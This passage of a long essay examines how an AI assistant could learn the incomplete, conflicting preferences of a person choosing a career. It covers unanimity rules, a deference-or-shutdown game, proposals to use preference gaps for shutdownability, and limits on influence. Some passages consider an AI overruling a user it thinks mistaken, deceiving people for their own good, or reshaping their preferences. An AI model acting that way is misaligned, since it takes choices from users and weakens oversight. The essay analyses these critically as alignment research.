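Each self gives D one point less than A, so A ranks above D. The selves disagree about every other pair. Selves 1 and 3 prefer both A and D to the orchestra, while Self 2 prefers neither to it.

Option D, like the earlier raise in salary, shows that an unranked pair is not a tie. If Ana were indifferent between the research post and the orchestra, she would prefer the orchestra to D, but two of her selves still prefer D. An AI that recorded a tie would therefore wrongly infer that Ana prefers the orchestra to D.

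The rule uses only the order of each self's scores, so doubling Self 2's scores makes no difference, although it changed the winner when the AI added them up. Simulating a second Ana who agrees with Self 2 makes no difference either. The rule meets all of Arrow's requirements except completeness. It is transitive because if every self prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then every self prefers X to Z.

Unanimity also picks out the rankings that don't depend on how much weight each self gets. Whatever positive weights an AI puts on Ana's selves, A will have a higher total than D. For any pair on which the selves disagree, some weights favour one option and some favour the other. Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, proves a related result for choices under uncertainty. He removes completeness from a standard list of axioms for rational choice, and finds that a convex set of expected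 utilities then represents the person's preferences, where a single one would have done before. (A convex set contains every weighted average of its members.)

### What kind of gap it is

The unanimity rule resembles the relation proposed by the economists Bernheim and Rangel, which left one pair of candidates unranked for May's cyclical student. Their relation requires agreement among a person's choices in different situations, rather than among her idealised selves. Under either rule, one dissenting verdict is enough to remove a ranking, so the result depends heavily on which verdicts count. Bernheim and Rangel could set aside the choice of a diner who misread the menu, since he made a mistake by his own standards. Setting aside Self 2, who hasn't misread anything, would be harder to justify in this way.

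Neither rule explains why a gap exists. Villiger's *AI-assisted rational decision-making* (2026) lists four explanations philosophers have given for hard choices. The person may not know something relevant, "better" may be too vague to apply, the values involved may be impossible to compare, or the options may be "on a par", as Ruth Chang argues. Chang thinks two options can be comparable and roughly similar in value, yet differ so much in kind that neither is better and they are not equally good. Villiger's example is a choice between becoming a physician, which represents the value of helping others, and becoming a philosopher, which represents the pursuit of truth.

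According to Chang, someone in this position can drift or commit. She drifts if she takes one option without endorsing anything about it. She commits if she puts herself behind some feature of it, and so gives herself a new reason to choose it. Villiger thinks that an AI can do little more for a drifter than toss a coin. It can do more for someone who wants to commit, because a conversation may prompt her to form her own reason, or she may adopt one from the AI's text. But if she simply obeys a chatbot that recommends medicine, she has not committed in Chang's sense.

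If Chang is right, Ana could close a gap by making a commitment, even where no amount of information would close it. An AI that had simulated her idealised selves in advance would keep reporting a gap between research and music after she had committed to music, unless it took the commitment into account. It would also have to be careful about its own influence. If it kept steering the conversation towards music and then treated her commitment as evidence of what she valued, it would be mistaking its own suggestion for her view.

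Gaps of this kind are hard to detect from behaviour. Villiger points out that someone who commits to tennis over soccer will behave as if she had always preferred tennis, and that someone who drifts between them will look indifferent. He suggests programming AI systems to flag a possible case of parity when the values at stake differ in kind, neither is clearly more important, and the data fit several explanations equally well. Gaps may be easier to detect in data about whole populations. Beresteanu and Rigotti (2025), in *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, give each option an upper and a lower utility, which allows some pairs to be incomparable. They show that with a suitable extra variable, an economist can sometimes rule out that everyone in a population has complete preferences, and they apply their methods to the 2018 midterm elections in Ohio. An AI still could not use such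 a result to tell which of Ana's own choices came from gaps.

### Gaps that a good learner cannot close

Some gaps would remain even if an AI made no mistakes in learning about a person. L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches someone what a new kind of life is like and also changes what she values. Her best-known example is having a child. A woman can't know how much she would value being a parent until she becomes one, and by then she may care less about parties and more about evenings at home.

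Villiger asks whether AI could help the woman, and assumes for the sake of argument that the AI draws correct conclusions from whatever data exist. He considers a proposal from medical ethics for a system that would use an incapacitated patient's emails, social media posts and other records to predict what the patient would want. In the case of parenthood, the records might show that the woman watches a lot of baby videos. To make a prediction from this, the system needs a generalisation such as "people who watch more baby videos get more out of being parents", which comes from other people's lives. Her own past can't provide a suitable generalisation, because she has never experienced anything like parenthood. Villiger concludes that her own values concerning parenthood remain hidden.

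This part of the argument isn't convincing enough to support the conclusion. A doctor's prognosis also relies on other people's cases, and a patient has good reason to listen to it if it is usually right about people like her. But Villiger also identifies a problem that remains even if the predictions are accurate. Suppose the AI knows exactly how parenthood would change the woman's values. It must still decide whether to judge parenthood by her current values or by the ones she would acquire, and more data about her won't settle how much each set should count. An idealised self who has had a child and one who has not could agree on all the facts and still give opposite advice.

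An option can also be so unfamiliar that a person's concepts don't apply to it. Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* illustrates this with imaginary memoirs by humans who serve ants. In one, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences has decided that the ants would probably like some ants to travel at close to the speed of light, so that those ants could watch other colonies develop faster. The Council stopped asking the ants about such things long ago. Conitzer doubts that the question of what they would want even has a meaning, since ants would have to be very different creatures to understand it. The Council could maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain, but it would then be relying on its own opinion of what is good for ants.

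The gap here arises because no creature that is still much like an ant has any view about relativistic travel, rather than because of disagreement. If the Council imagined ants clever enough to have a view, it would face the same doubts that ordinary Joe had about galaxy Joe. Conitzer has in mind an AI as far above humans as humans are above ants, and he accepts that many alignment researchers are working on something more modest. An AI that helps Ana choose a job will meet few options of this sort.

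Another of his memoirs shows the harm in avoiding such options altogether. In it, humans may do only things that ants can recognise, such as leading an infected ant away from its colony. They understand the fungus that is killing the ants, but they may not make an antifungal because that is too far beyond anything ants could understand, and many colonies collapse.

### What an AI can do at a gap

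Asking Ana is a sensible first step, since she may have a view that the AI has missed. But the question should let her answer that she can't rank the options. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that a perfectly rational person can look error-prone if she has to choose between options she can't compare. They imagine someone with two utility functions who, when forced to choose, combines them using a weight that varies a little each time.

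Suppose that one option beats another by d₁ on the first function and by d₂ on the second, and that the weight on the first function has mean t and standard deviation τ. If the weight is approximately normally distributed, she chooses the first option with probability

Φ[(t·d₁ + (1 − t)·d₂) / (τ·|d₁ − d₂|)],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula resembles a standard model of random error, except that the apparent error grows when the two functions pull in opposite directions.

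Suppose Ana's two utility functions are those of Selves 1 and 2, and the weight on Self 1 varies around an average of 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The research post beats the orchestra by 4 points for Self 1 and loses by 10 for Self 2, so Ana picks the post when the weight on Self 1 is above about 0.71, which happens 44 per cent of the time. She picks A over D every time, because A is a point better for both selves. An AI that assumed she had one utility function and made random mistakes would conclude that she was careless about her career, although she would never accept the worse contract. Benavoli and colleagues point out that developers usually train language models on forced comparisons of this kind.

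The AI could also defer to Ana, in which case it matters whether she appears to make errors. In the game that Benavoli and colleagues analyse, an AI can carry out a proposal, keep things as they are, or put the proposal to a person, who then allows it or switches the AI off. The AI's only goal is to maximise the person's utility, which it has to infer from the preferences they report. Suppose a proposal is equally likely to be worth 10 or −8 to Ana, and the status quo is worth 0. Acting at once has an expected value of 1. Deferring has an expected value of 5 if she is rational, because she will accept the proposal if it is worth 10 and refuse it if it is worth −8.

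If a person is rational and has a single utility function, an AI that is uncertain about that function always does at least as well by deferring to her. If she makes mistakes and the AI is certain of her utility, deferring is never best. An AI that is sure the proposal is worth 1 can only lose by giving her a chance to refuse it. If she makes mistakes and the AI is uncertain, whether it should defer depends on its beliefs and how she errs. So an AI that was certain of Ana's values, and treated the gaps in her preferences as mistakes, would overrule her.

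Benavoli and colleagues then let the person say that options are incomparable, and let the AI count one result as better only if it is better on her several utility functions together. They prove that deferring to a rational person is then never dominated, meaning that no other action is better in this sense, which is weaker than proving that deferring is best. Suppose Ana is living near her parents, the AI proposes the research post, and all three selves count. If the AI defers, she stays where she is, because the model assumes that she accepts only clear improvements. Neither that result nor sending her to the laboratory without asking is dominated. Benavoli and colleagues say that their result holds where one action is strictly better than the other, and that in all other cases the AI stays undecided and does nothing. This last step protects Ana, so a designer would have to make sure that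 an undecided AI really did nothing.

The results also rest on several idealised assumptions. The person reports her preferences honestly, the AI updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and both know the statistical model that generates her tastes and errors. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees fail if the AI and the person have different beliefs about the world. This is a serious limitation for an AI that follows idealised preferences, since the reason for idealising is that it may know things she doesn't. If Ana refuses the research post because she wrongly thinks the laboratory is about to close, the theorem gives the AI no reason to defer to her. (The paper also proposes giving shutdown commands absolute priority over any number of ordinary tasks, which is where the "non-Archimedean" utilities of its title come in.)

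An AI might instead keep Ana's options open, as CEV would. This makes sense if she is likely to learn something in the meantime. It is less useful if the two lives are on a par, and waiting has its own drawbacks. *On the aversion to incomplete preferences* models people who dislike being unable to rank their options. For them, a single unranked pair can make a whole set of options less attractive, so they might prefer to have fewer options.

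If Ana has to decide now, the AI can pick any option that no other option beats, which means A, B or C but not D. Benavoli and colleagues also consider a stricter test, which permits an option only if it is best according to at least one utility function. The stricter test would exclude the part-time research post in her parents' town, which the selves scored 6, 5 and 7, because none of them likes it best. But no other option beats the post, and it is the most obvious compromise, which seems a good reason to use the more permissive test.

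Options are harder to compare when chance is involved. Suppose two lottery tickets depend on the same coin toss. The first gives Ana the research post on heads and the orchestra on tails, and the second gives her the orchestra on heads and the worse contract on tails. She can't rank the two tickets' results against each other, whichever way the coin lands. She therefore need not prefer either ticket, according to a principle called Statewise Maximality. But both tickets give her an even chance of the orchestra, and otherwise the first gives her the research post and the second gives her the worse contract. She must therefore prefer the first, according to another principle, Stochastic Dominance.

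Francis and Gustafsson (2025) argue in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* that Stochastic Dominance is right in cases like this. Ana's selves would agree, since each of them expects half a point more from the first ticket. An AI should look for unanimity about the gambles themselves, because it would miss this agreement if it only compared the results one at a time.

### Trading down without noticing

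If her AI may pick any unbeaten option, Ana can suffer the same kind of loss that gaps in her preferences made possible earlier. The AI could swap the research post for the orchestra and then the orchestra for D, leaving her in her old job on a worse contract. The unanimity rule gives her no reason to refuse either trade, even though she doesn't prefer them as she would the trades in a money pump for cyclic preferences.

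Sami Petersen reports in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that John Wentworth and David Lorell used this kind of sequence to argue that agents with incomplete preferences will follow plans that are certain to turn out worse than other available plans. They were criticising Elliott Thornley's suggestion that gaps in an AI's preferences could be used to make it willing to shut down. The reply is that Ana can adopt a rule of refusing anything worse than an option she has already given up, so once she has left A for the orchestra, she must turn down D.

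Sami Petersen turns this reply into a formal rule for choosing between plans. At each step, the agent considers the plans its present preferences allow and picks one that was not worse than any of the others at an earlier step. At the start, Ana could plan to keep A, to move to the orchestra and stay there, or to move to the orchestra and then to D. The third plan is worse than the first, so she never carries it out. Petersen proves that the rule prevents such losses for agents who reconsider their plans at every step and for agents who reason backwards from the last choice. Agents who stick to their first plan are even easier to protect. The preferences need not be transitive, as long as no cycle among them includes a strict preference.

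The rule requires Ana's AI to remember the offers she has turned down. A new assistant with information only about her current job and preferences would have no reason to object to swapping the orchestra for D.

The rule has Ana refuse D even after the university has given the better contract, A, to someone else. One could also object that A should no longer matter once she can't have it. The best answer is that, by her present preferences, she loses nothing by refusing, since D does not rank above the orchestra. If a year of rehearsals turned all her selves against orchestral life, D would rank above it and the rule would let her take the job. She would then be worse off than if she had kept A, but only because her preferences had changed, and no rule about gaps can prevent that.

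A subtler worry is that the rule will gradually fill in the gaps in her preferences. Once she has chosen the orchestra, she turns down D whenever it comes up, just as she would if she preferred the orchestra. After enough choices, she might behave exactly like someone with complete preferences. Sami Petersen replies with the example of a mule that can't compare hay with water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will stop, but it was free to walk either way. He also proves that agents who do not foresee what options they will face never fill in all their gaps, and that they fill in none if no new options appear.

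A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objects that the rule only moves all the filling in to the first step. The objection has some force in Ana's case, because whoever makes the first choice between research and music also decides which later offers she will refuse. An AI that picked the orchestra for her at random would therefore settle more than that first choice. It would be better for the AI to leave the choice to her and use the rule to protect her afterwards.

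### How much guidance remains

Ana's four options form six pairs, and the unanimity rule ranks only one of them. Consulting more selves can remove rankings but never add any. If each self ordered each pair by tossing a coin, three selves would agree on a quarter of the pairs on average, and ten would agree on one pair in 512. Ana's selves all developed from the same woman, so they should agree much more often than that. But each self has a veto, so including the version whom a brainwasher had turned into a paperclip maximiser could remove most of the rankings. The unanimity rule therefore needs rules for which selves to include, at least as much as a parliament does.

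If the rule requires only a large majority, cycles can return, like the one in which two thirds of Ana's selves supported each step. A self with consistent preferences can agree with at most two of the three steps in such a cycle, so the cycle is impossible if every ranking needs the support of more than two thirds of the selves. With ten options, the same reasoning gives a threshold of 90 per cent. An AI could therefore ignore a few eccentric selves when it had many selves to consult and few options to compare. *Comparative Incompleteness* (Karni and Vierø, 2022) develops measures of how incomplete a person's preferences are, which the AI could use to track how much guidance it was losing.

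But counting agreement only among Ana's four options makes the problem look worse than it is, because three of them are good lives. Suppose we add a job at a firm that cheats its staff, which every self scores at −5. The selves all rank the four original options above it, so they now agree about five of the ten pairs. Carlsmith similarly observes that his idealised selves would all reject a life of eating bricks. People's idealised selves may agree about most of what to avoid while disagreeing about what is best, and an AI that reliably kept Ana away from the worst options would already help her a lot.

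Her selves would presumably also agree about many everyday tasks. All of them would want her to read a contract before signing it, to hold out for A when the university offers D, and to ask for more time if she might learn something useful. This agreement doesn't settle whether she should be a researcher, a musician or a daughter who lives near her parents. The AI can't settle it by doing nothing, either, because she would then lose the research post by default, and her selves don't all agree on that any more than on accepting it. The AI can tell her that her selves disagree and why, and remind her that her answer to the university is due by Friday.

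## Giving the AI a target other than idealised preferences

Ana's assistant can explain why her idealised selves disagree. But its designers wanted idealisation to show what she really valued, and idealisation has produced three different answers. Several writers conclude that an AI should aim at something else. Their proposals start from Ana's own choice, the standards of an assistant's job, the reasons behind her preferences, or the way her preferences change.

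### Leaving the choice to Ana

Carlsmith concludes that people partly create their values by choosing them. This is part of what he calls active ethics, a term he adapts from Ruth Chang. On a passive view, the right values for Ana already exist, and her task is to discover them and conform to them. Someone who defines value by idealised preferences can be as passive as someone who believes in objective value, since she still looks outside herself for an authority.

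Carlsmith shows the problem with a simple version of the passive view. Suppose Ana should do whatever she would do with full information, and she now has full information. By this rule, she should do whatever she would do in her current situation. But she would try to do what she should, which sends her back to the rule, and she can escape this circle only by making a decision.

A person can still take advice from her hypothetical selves. Carlsmith sometimes imagines a ghost version of himself that can travel anywhere in space and time and replay events differently, but is not much cleverer than he is. If the ghost said "don't", he would be inclined to listen. He trusts it partly because he can understand it, and he trusts it less as he imagines it building civilisations and enormous brains. He does not have to obey it at any stage. A friend of his was upset by the thought that his idealised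 self might resemble the Harry Potter villain Voldemort. Carlsmith replies that the friend could reject that self, even if every method of idealisation led to it.

Suppose all three of Ana's selves came to favour the research post. An AI that followed ideal advisors would treat the question as settled. An assistant built on Carlsmith's view would tell her about the agreement and how each self reached it, then help her join the orchestra if she still wanted to. It would also have to involve her in deciding which selves to simulate. Carlsmith thinks people make creative choices throughout their reflection, and an assistant that only asked Ana to pick from selves it had selected would already have made some of those choices for her.

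Carlsmith admits he has no worked-out account of how such a choice differs from an arbitrary one. This is a bigger problem for a theory of value than for a designer, who can leave a decision to Ana without knowing what would make it a good one. But the designer still needs to know how the assistant should behave while she is deciding, and how it should handle small matters without asking her.

### The standards of an assistant's job

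In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) look to the assistant's role for guidance. They criticise what they call the preferentist approach, which takes preferences as basic and tries to satisfy them. In their view, people construct their preferences from values and reasons, and some of those values may have no common measure. A single numerical function may be good enough for a narrow task where a person is willing to trade one thing against another. Ana might happily let software trade price against journey time when it books her trains, but she has never agreed to a rate for trading music against her parents.

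Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore argue that a general-purpose assistant should aim at "the normative ideal of a good assistant", and that more specialised systems should follow standards suited to their tasks. The people affected by a system should negotiate those standards. The result would be many AI systems with different norms, instead of one system serving everybody's combined preferences.

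A good human assistant gives some idea of what this would mean for Ana. He would remind her about Friday, give her the facts she needed and not accept the post without her permission. He could do this without knowing which life was best for her. His role would also limit what he did to other people on her behalf. Suppose the university would raise Ana's salary if her assistant invented a rival offer. An ideal advisor concerned only with Ana's good might recommend the lie. Universities would be unlikely to agree to a standard that allowed such lies, so an assistant following negotiated standards would refuse.

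It is less clear how far a good assistant should question what Ana says she wants. A secretary would type her letter of refusal, while a careers counsellor would ask why she was writing it. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) suggests letting users decide. Some may want a system that just follows instructions, and others may authorise one to help align their actions with their higher-order goals. The paper calls the second arrangement "consented guidance" and contrasts it with a system that imposes such goals. Ana could choose the counsellor, but she would then be relying on a meta-preference, and her meta-preferences might conflict too.

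### The reasons behind a preference

Whichever role the assistant takes, it has to understand what Ana cares about. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that preferences are a poor guide to this. If someone puts her career before her relationships, her ranking looks the same whether she is ambitious or giving in to pressure from others. Self 1's score of 10 for the research post doesn't show her reasons either.

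Edelman and colleagues also object to idealisation itself. Economists and philosophers have tried to "launder" preferences by removing the effects of error, addiction and similar distortions. But someone has to decide what counts as full information and which circumstances discredit a choice, and a ranking of options can't settle either question. Edelman and colleagues think economists and philosophers borrow the answers from ideas about authenticity and human flourishing. They would rather have an AI represent such ideas explicitly, using what they call thick models of value.

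Plain written instructions are not enough to guide an AI. An AI told to be helpful might give a student the answers to a take-home exam, refuse, or explain the concepts without giving the answers, because the word "helpful" doesn't determine which of these it should do.

One thick model represents a value as a policy of attention, meaning what a person looks for when she makes a meaningful choice. Oliver Klingefjord, a co-author of *Full-Stack Alignment*, developed the model with other researchers. They define values as "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". They had a language model interview people about difficult cases, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl considering an abortion. Some participants initially wanted ChatGPT to tell her not to have the abortion because of what the Bible says. On reflection, they paid attention to things like whether she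 could consult trusted mentors with more life experience.

Participants then judged whether someone would become wiser by following one value rather than another in that situation. The researchers combined these judgments into a graph and used it to identify the group's wisest values. According to Edelman and colleagues, 89 per cent of a representative sample of Americans thought both the process and its output were fair, even if their own value didn't win. This is encouraging evidence that people who disagree can accept the method, but it doesn't show whether the interviews uncovered values people already had or led them towards more agreeable ones. Edelman and colleagues list the difference between genuine moral assistance and subtle manipulation as an open research question, and describe thick models as still mostly theoretical.

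An ideal advisor would give Ana a verdict, whereas this kind of assistant would ask what she pays attention to when she pictures each life. She might realise that the orchestra attracts her because she would be making something with other people, and that she imagines the laboratory in the same way. A research post in a close-knit team would then suit her much better than a solitary one, though she had scored "research" as a single option. Edelman and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a user asks for help with "healthy living". Their assistant might find that she wants to enjoy physical activity and cares less about improving her test results.

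When two values conflict, Edelman and colleagues suggest looking for a more comprehensive value that explains when each should come first. For example, honesty and tact conflict when a friend asks what you think of his terrible poem. Respect for him might be a reason to be frank if he is about to pay to publish it, and to be gentle if he wrote it for his mother's funeral.

### Holding to old aims or following new ones

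Ana's values may change while the assistant is learning about them. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon*, calls this the Anchoring Problem. He imagines a personalised advisor that keeps one model of its user as she is and another of the person she aspires to be, and tries to help her become more like that person. Her aspirations may be incomplete, contradictory or unrealistic, and they will probably change. The advisor could "drop anchor" and hold her to the values she started with, or "chase the horizon" and adopt whatever aspirations she has now.

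Lang's main example is a lapsed vegetarian whose host offers her meat. The advisor reminds her that she wants to be a vegetarian again, and she replies that this isn't who she is. The advisor's model of her may always have been wrong, or she may have changed her mind. She may also just be tempted, and disowning her ideal as an excuse. Saying she *never* held the ideal suggests a bad model, and saying she *no longer* holds it suggests a change of mind, but someone making excuses could say either.

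Lang also draws on the philosopher Agnes Callard. A tourist with one day in a town may have to choose between a hike and a concert. The two desires compete for her time, but each makes sense from the standpoint of the other. The vegetarian's desires conflict more deeply, because she thinks the taste of meat shouldn't count at all. Callard holds that weakness of will is possible only in the second kind of conflict. The advisor should normally support the standpoint that the user endorses, but there are exceptions such as Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery even though he believes it is wrong.

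Lang therefore proposes that the advisor and user reason together by exchanging reasons. The advisor expects the user to keep yesterday's aims unless something has changed, and asks for more explanation when a change is abrupt, large and poorly motivated. If the conversation settles nothing, it waits before revising its models. Lang gives three reasons. The advisor sees little of the user's life and needs her testimony. She can't delegate deciding what to aspire to, which is close to Carlsmith's view. And she needs others' help to work out what she wants, because she doesn't yet fully grasp the values she aspires to. But Lang's advisor still tells the user what it thinks she would tell herself if she were more like the person she wished to be, so the proposal still relies partly on idealisation.

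Suppose Ana has talked for years about becoming a musician, then announces that she never really wanted to. An ideal advisor has its own informed view of her life, so her announcement might make little difference to its advice. Lang's advisor would ask what had happened. If she had played badly at a rehearsal that day, it could remind her of other bad rehearsals she had got over. If she had spent the past month visiting her father in hospital, it would have a better reason to think her aims had changed.

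However, asking for more explanation of abrupt changes would still allow gradual ones. The version of Armstrong who came to value rocks as much as people might have explained every step satisfactorily. Some abrupt changes are also genuine, since people sometimes realise in an afternoon that they are in the wrong career.

Lang accepts that a personalised advisor can't be neutral about how values change. He considers letting users personalise the advisor's theory of how values change too, but finds this self-defeating, because an advisor that approved a user's new theory would be abandoning the one it had used to approve it. A designer therefore has to settle some contested questions about values before the assistant can help Ana with hers.

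### Limits on how an assistant may change her

The conversation will also influence Ana. Lang worries that users may accept false claims about themselves from an AI, and that the claims may then come true. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) think alignment is mainly about governing this kind of influence. They describe preferences as layered, from immediate wants to lasting values, and partly constructed through interaction. An AI that only had to satisfy people's preferences could therefore succeed by changing them.

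Kanwal and Tran judge the whole path, or trajectory, of a person's circumstances, beliefs and preferences, together with the AI's actions. They write it as τ, and it runs from time 0 to time T. The AI tries to improve its estimate of her well-being, but only along trajectories that meet several conditions. One of these is reflective endorsement:

J_refl(τ) = D_refl(τ; θ_T) < ε_refl.

Here θ_T stands for Ana's preferences at time T. D_refl measures how dissatisfied she would be with the trajectory, judged by those preferences. It is high if she would think that a readily available change of course would have been better. J_refl is the score the trajectory receives, and ε_refl is the most dissatisfaction the designer will tolerate. So when Ana looks back with her values at time T, she should not regret too much about how she got there.

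An ideal advisor judges Ana's life with knowledge she will never have, whereas θ_T belongs to the actual future Ana, whom a researcher could eventually interview. But the altruist who became an egoist after reading a novel doesn't regret reading it. The choice of T also matters, because Ana might miss the orchestra badly after one winter in the laboratory but hardly at all after ten years. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge this and mention looking at a longer window instead.

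Kanwal and Tran rely on another condition, bounded influence, to prevent the AI from producing the approval it needs. This condition compares Ana's expected preferences with what they would have been under a baseline policy, such as minimal intervention. It limits both the gap between the two at any time and the sum of the gaps over time. Suppose an assistant's enthusiasm for science makes music matter less to Ana, by two points a month on a 100-point scale. The gap is 2 after one month and 10 after five, and the five monthly gaps add up to 30. If the limits are 10 for the gap and 25 for the sum, the assistant exceeds the limit on the sum in the fifth month and the limit on the gap in the sixth. They describe the limit on the gap as a limit on the speed of change, but it would let the assistant move Ana the full ten points in the first month.

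Their assistant might therefore withhold recommendations that an ideal advisor would make. Suppose reading stories about great discoveries every day would turn Ana into a contented researcher. An ideal advisor who thought research was best for her could recommend the stories. Kanwal and Tran's assistant would have to leave them out if they moved her too far from the baseline, however pleased she would be afterwards.

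A lot depends on the baseline. Kanwal and Tran say that an educational AI might be compared with a human tutor, who is supposed to change the student. They admit that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable for someone whose preferences are developing under addiction or discrimination, since the AI may need to intervene to protect her agency. More generally, they say alignment remains underdetermined until someone decides which changes count as improvements.

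### Correcting plain mistakes

Idealisation deals easily with the man who mistakes bleach for water, and the alternatives can help him too. Carlsmith thinks people have to choose their ends, but this man already has one, to quench his thirst, and bleach won't do that. A good assistant would warn him. An interviewer who asked what he wanted in a drink would soon learn that he didn't want bleach, and Lang's advisor would explain why it doubted him.

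Kanwal and Tran have a separate condition for factual errors that does not cover moral disagreements. The AI's behaviour must not be expected to increase the errors that shape a person's preferences, and the AI may reduce them where the evidence is reliable. An assistant that silently watched the man drink would satisfy this condition, so it would need some other reason to speak, such as its aim of improving his well-being.

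Suppose Ana is about to refuse the research post because she wrongly thinks the laboratory is closing. An AI that followed idealised preferences could disregard her mistake. If the decision belongs to Ana, the assistant has to persuade her, and it may fail. That is a disadvantage of leaving the choice to her, but having the choice also protects her when the assistant is wrong.

Another danger is that an assistant will learn to agree with her. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, point out that people say they want accurate and honest AI but often reward it for agreeing with them. They propose a fixed floor for all users. The AI would aim for competence, meaning that it solves the user's actual problem, within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Style and many trade-offs between values could vary above the floor. They think it helps to ask people what they would prefer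 if one of their beliefs turned out to be false, a method they associate with Zhi-Xuan and colleagues. However, people's existing beliefs can still distort their answers. They would measure accuracy against the world, for example by scoring the AI's forecasts.

This partly returns to idealisation, because Kazeev and Phan say the floor expresses what people "aspire to when reflecting on the AI they would actually want to encounter". That is a prediction about reflective preferences, and it could be wrong about some people, who might still want a flattering AI after careful thought. But it covers much less than CEV does. Ana's three selves want different lives for her, but all three could want her assistant to tell her that the laboratory is staying open. Kazeev and Phan leave the choice between those lives to her, since they treat choosing a contested goal as a legitimate trade-off between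 values.

### Where the conflict goes

Even the standards on this short list can conflict. Kazeev and Phan note that inflated confidence can help people train for a marathon or stick with a medical treatment. An AI judged only by results would therefore learn to deceive people for their own good. Kazeev and Phan forbid this by treating honesty as a limit on what the AI may do, so that no benefit can outweigh it. If no useful action satisfies all the limits, the AI can decline.

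These limits allow some compromises. The AI may write a persuasive sales pitch, because users would abandon an assistant that scolded them for asking, but it may not invent a testimonial. If a law requires it to omit something, it should omit as little as possible and disclose the omission where it can. But some governments require AI systems to endorse particular claims. If those claims are false and the law doesn't permit silence, the AI can't meet all the limits, and the developer has to obey the law or leave the market.

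Declining is a useful last resort for an AI asked to lie, but it wouldn't help Ana with her Friday deadline.

The other proposals have conflicts of their own. A good assistant should be candid with Ana and respect her wishes, but it might be unable to do both if she asked it not to mention the laboratory again while she still believed it was closing. The standards might not settle this, and it is not obvious who should negotiate them. Ana's parents have a stake in whether she moves, but she might not want them to influence what her assistant tells her. Kazeev and Phan add that people who accept harmful practices may write those practices into any standards they negotiate.

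Finding a more comprehensive value may not help Ana either. She might find two that both make sense of her other values but favour different lives, such as using her talents well and being there for people who need her. Judgments about which values are wiser can also form a cycle, just as votes can. A graph algorithm could still pick a winner, but its designer would have to choose how to handle the cycle, as the designer of a voting rule does.

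Kanwal and Tran's conditions could leave the AI with no acceptable path, since Ana might regret every path except one that required too much influence. Kanwal and Tran also want the AI to limit conflict between the layers of her preferences. It could do this by getting her to care less about music, which the limit on influence might permit if the change was small enough. They discuss a more cautious rule from earlier work by Micah Carroll and others, which allows only policies that are at least as good as inaction according to every set of preferences under consideration. Kanwal and Tran point out that inaction always passes this test, so the rule would often recommend doing nothing.

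Incoherence therefore still arises, but in different places, and in some of them it is easier to deal with. People can debate in public whether an assistant may accept a job without permission, apply the answer to millions of users, and test whether the assistant follows the rule. By contrast, few people other than Ana could judge whether Self 2's route to music was a good way to reflect. A standard can also settle who makes a decision without settling which decision is best, and often an assistant only needs to know who decides.

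These advantages depend a good deal on Ana being able to choose, answer questions and look back on the result. If she were unconscious and her assistant had to advise her doctors, it could not reason with her. It could still follow the standards of a good guardian, but those standards commonly include asking what the patient would have wanted.

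## What can be learned from the behaviour of an inconsistent person

An assistant guessing what an unconscious Ana would have wanted would start from her past actions. Much of value learning also infers a person's goals from their actions, even when the person is awake. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning. It requires an assumption about how goals lead to actions, which is hard to get right for people who make mistakes or contradict themselves.

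### The noisy-choice model

Researchers usually assume that people are more likely to choose better options, but don't always choose the best one. The probability that Ana picks option x is proportional to exp(βU(x)), where U(x) is the option's utility to her and β measures how reliably she chooses. She picks at random if β is 0, and comes closer to always picking the best option as β grows. Suppose the research post is worth 10 to her and the orchestra 6. She picks the post 88 per cent of the time if β is 0.5, and 60 per cent of the time if β is 0.1.

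An AI can use this formula to infer her utilities from her choices. But it learns only the product of β and the difference in utility, so a reliable chooser with mild preferences looks the same as an unreliable one with strong preferences.

The formula works well for random slips, such as pressing the wrong button, that become rarer as more depends on the choice, but badly for errors that always go the same way. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. Suppose she smokes on nine days out of ten and β is 1. The formula then values smoking 2.2 points above not smoking, and another year of the same behaviour only makes the AI more confident in that estimate. The AI could predict her smoking almost perfectly and still be wrong about what she values.

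### The route past the doughnut shop

Evans and colleagues built a model that includes particular biases as well as random noise. Its simulated people can have false beliefs, and they can discount the future hyperbolically, so that a benefit d steps away counts for only 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. If k is 1 and the steps are days, someone prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, because the $110 counts for only $55. She also prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but on day 30 she changes her mind and takes the $100. People who foresee such reversals are called sophisticated, and those who don't are called naive.

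In the main example, Alice sets out towards a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Another branch of the same shop was closer to where she started. If she wanted doughnuts, she should have gone to the nearer branch, and if she wanted the café, she should have kept walking.

An invented example shows how naive discounting explains this. Suppose doughnuts are worth 8 to Alice when she eats them and −4 one step later, while the café is worth 2 and then 8, making it much better overall. The nearer doughnut shop is three steps away, the one on her route is four and the café is five. With k equal to 1, Alice values the nearer shop at 1.2 and the café at 1.5 when she sets out, so she heads for the café. At the door of the second shop, she values the doughnuts at 6 and the café at only 3.7, so she goes in.

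The program calculates how likely each of many combinations of utilities, beliefs, discounting and noise would be to produce Alice's path. It infers that she is either very erratic or naive about temptation. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnuts, but not by enough to have walked past them. Beth, who has similar tastes but foresees the temptation, takes a longer route to avoid the doughnut shop.

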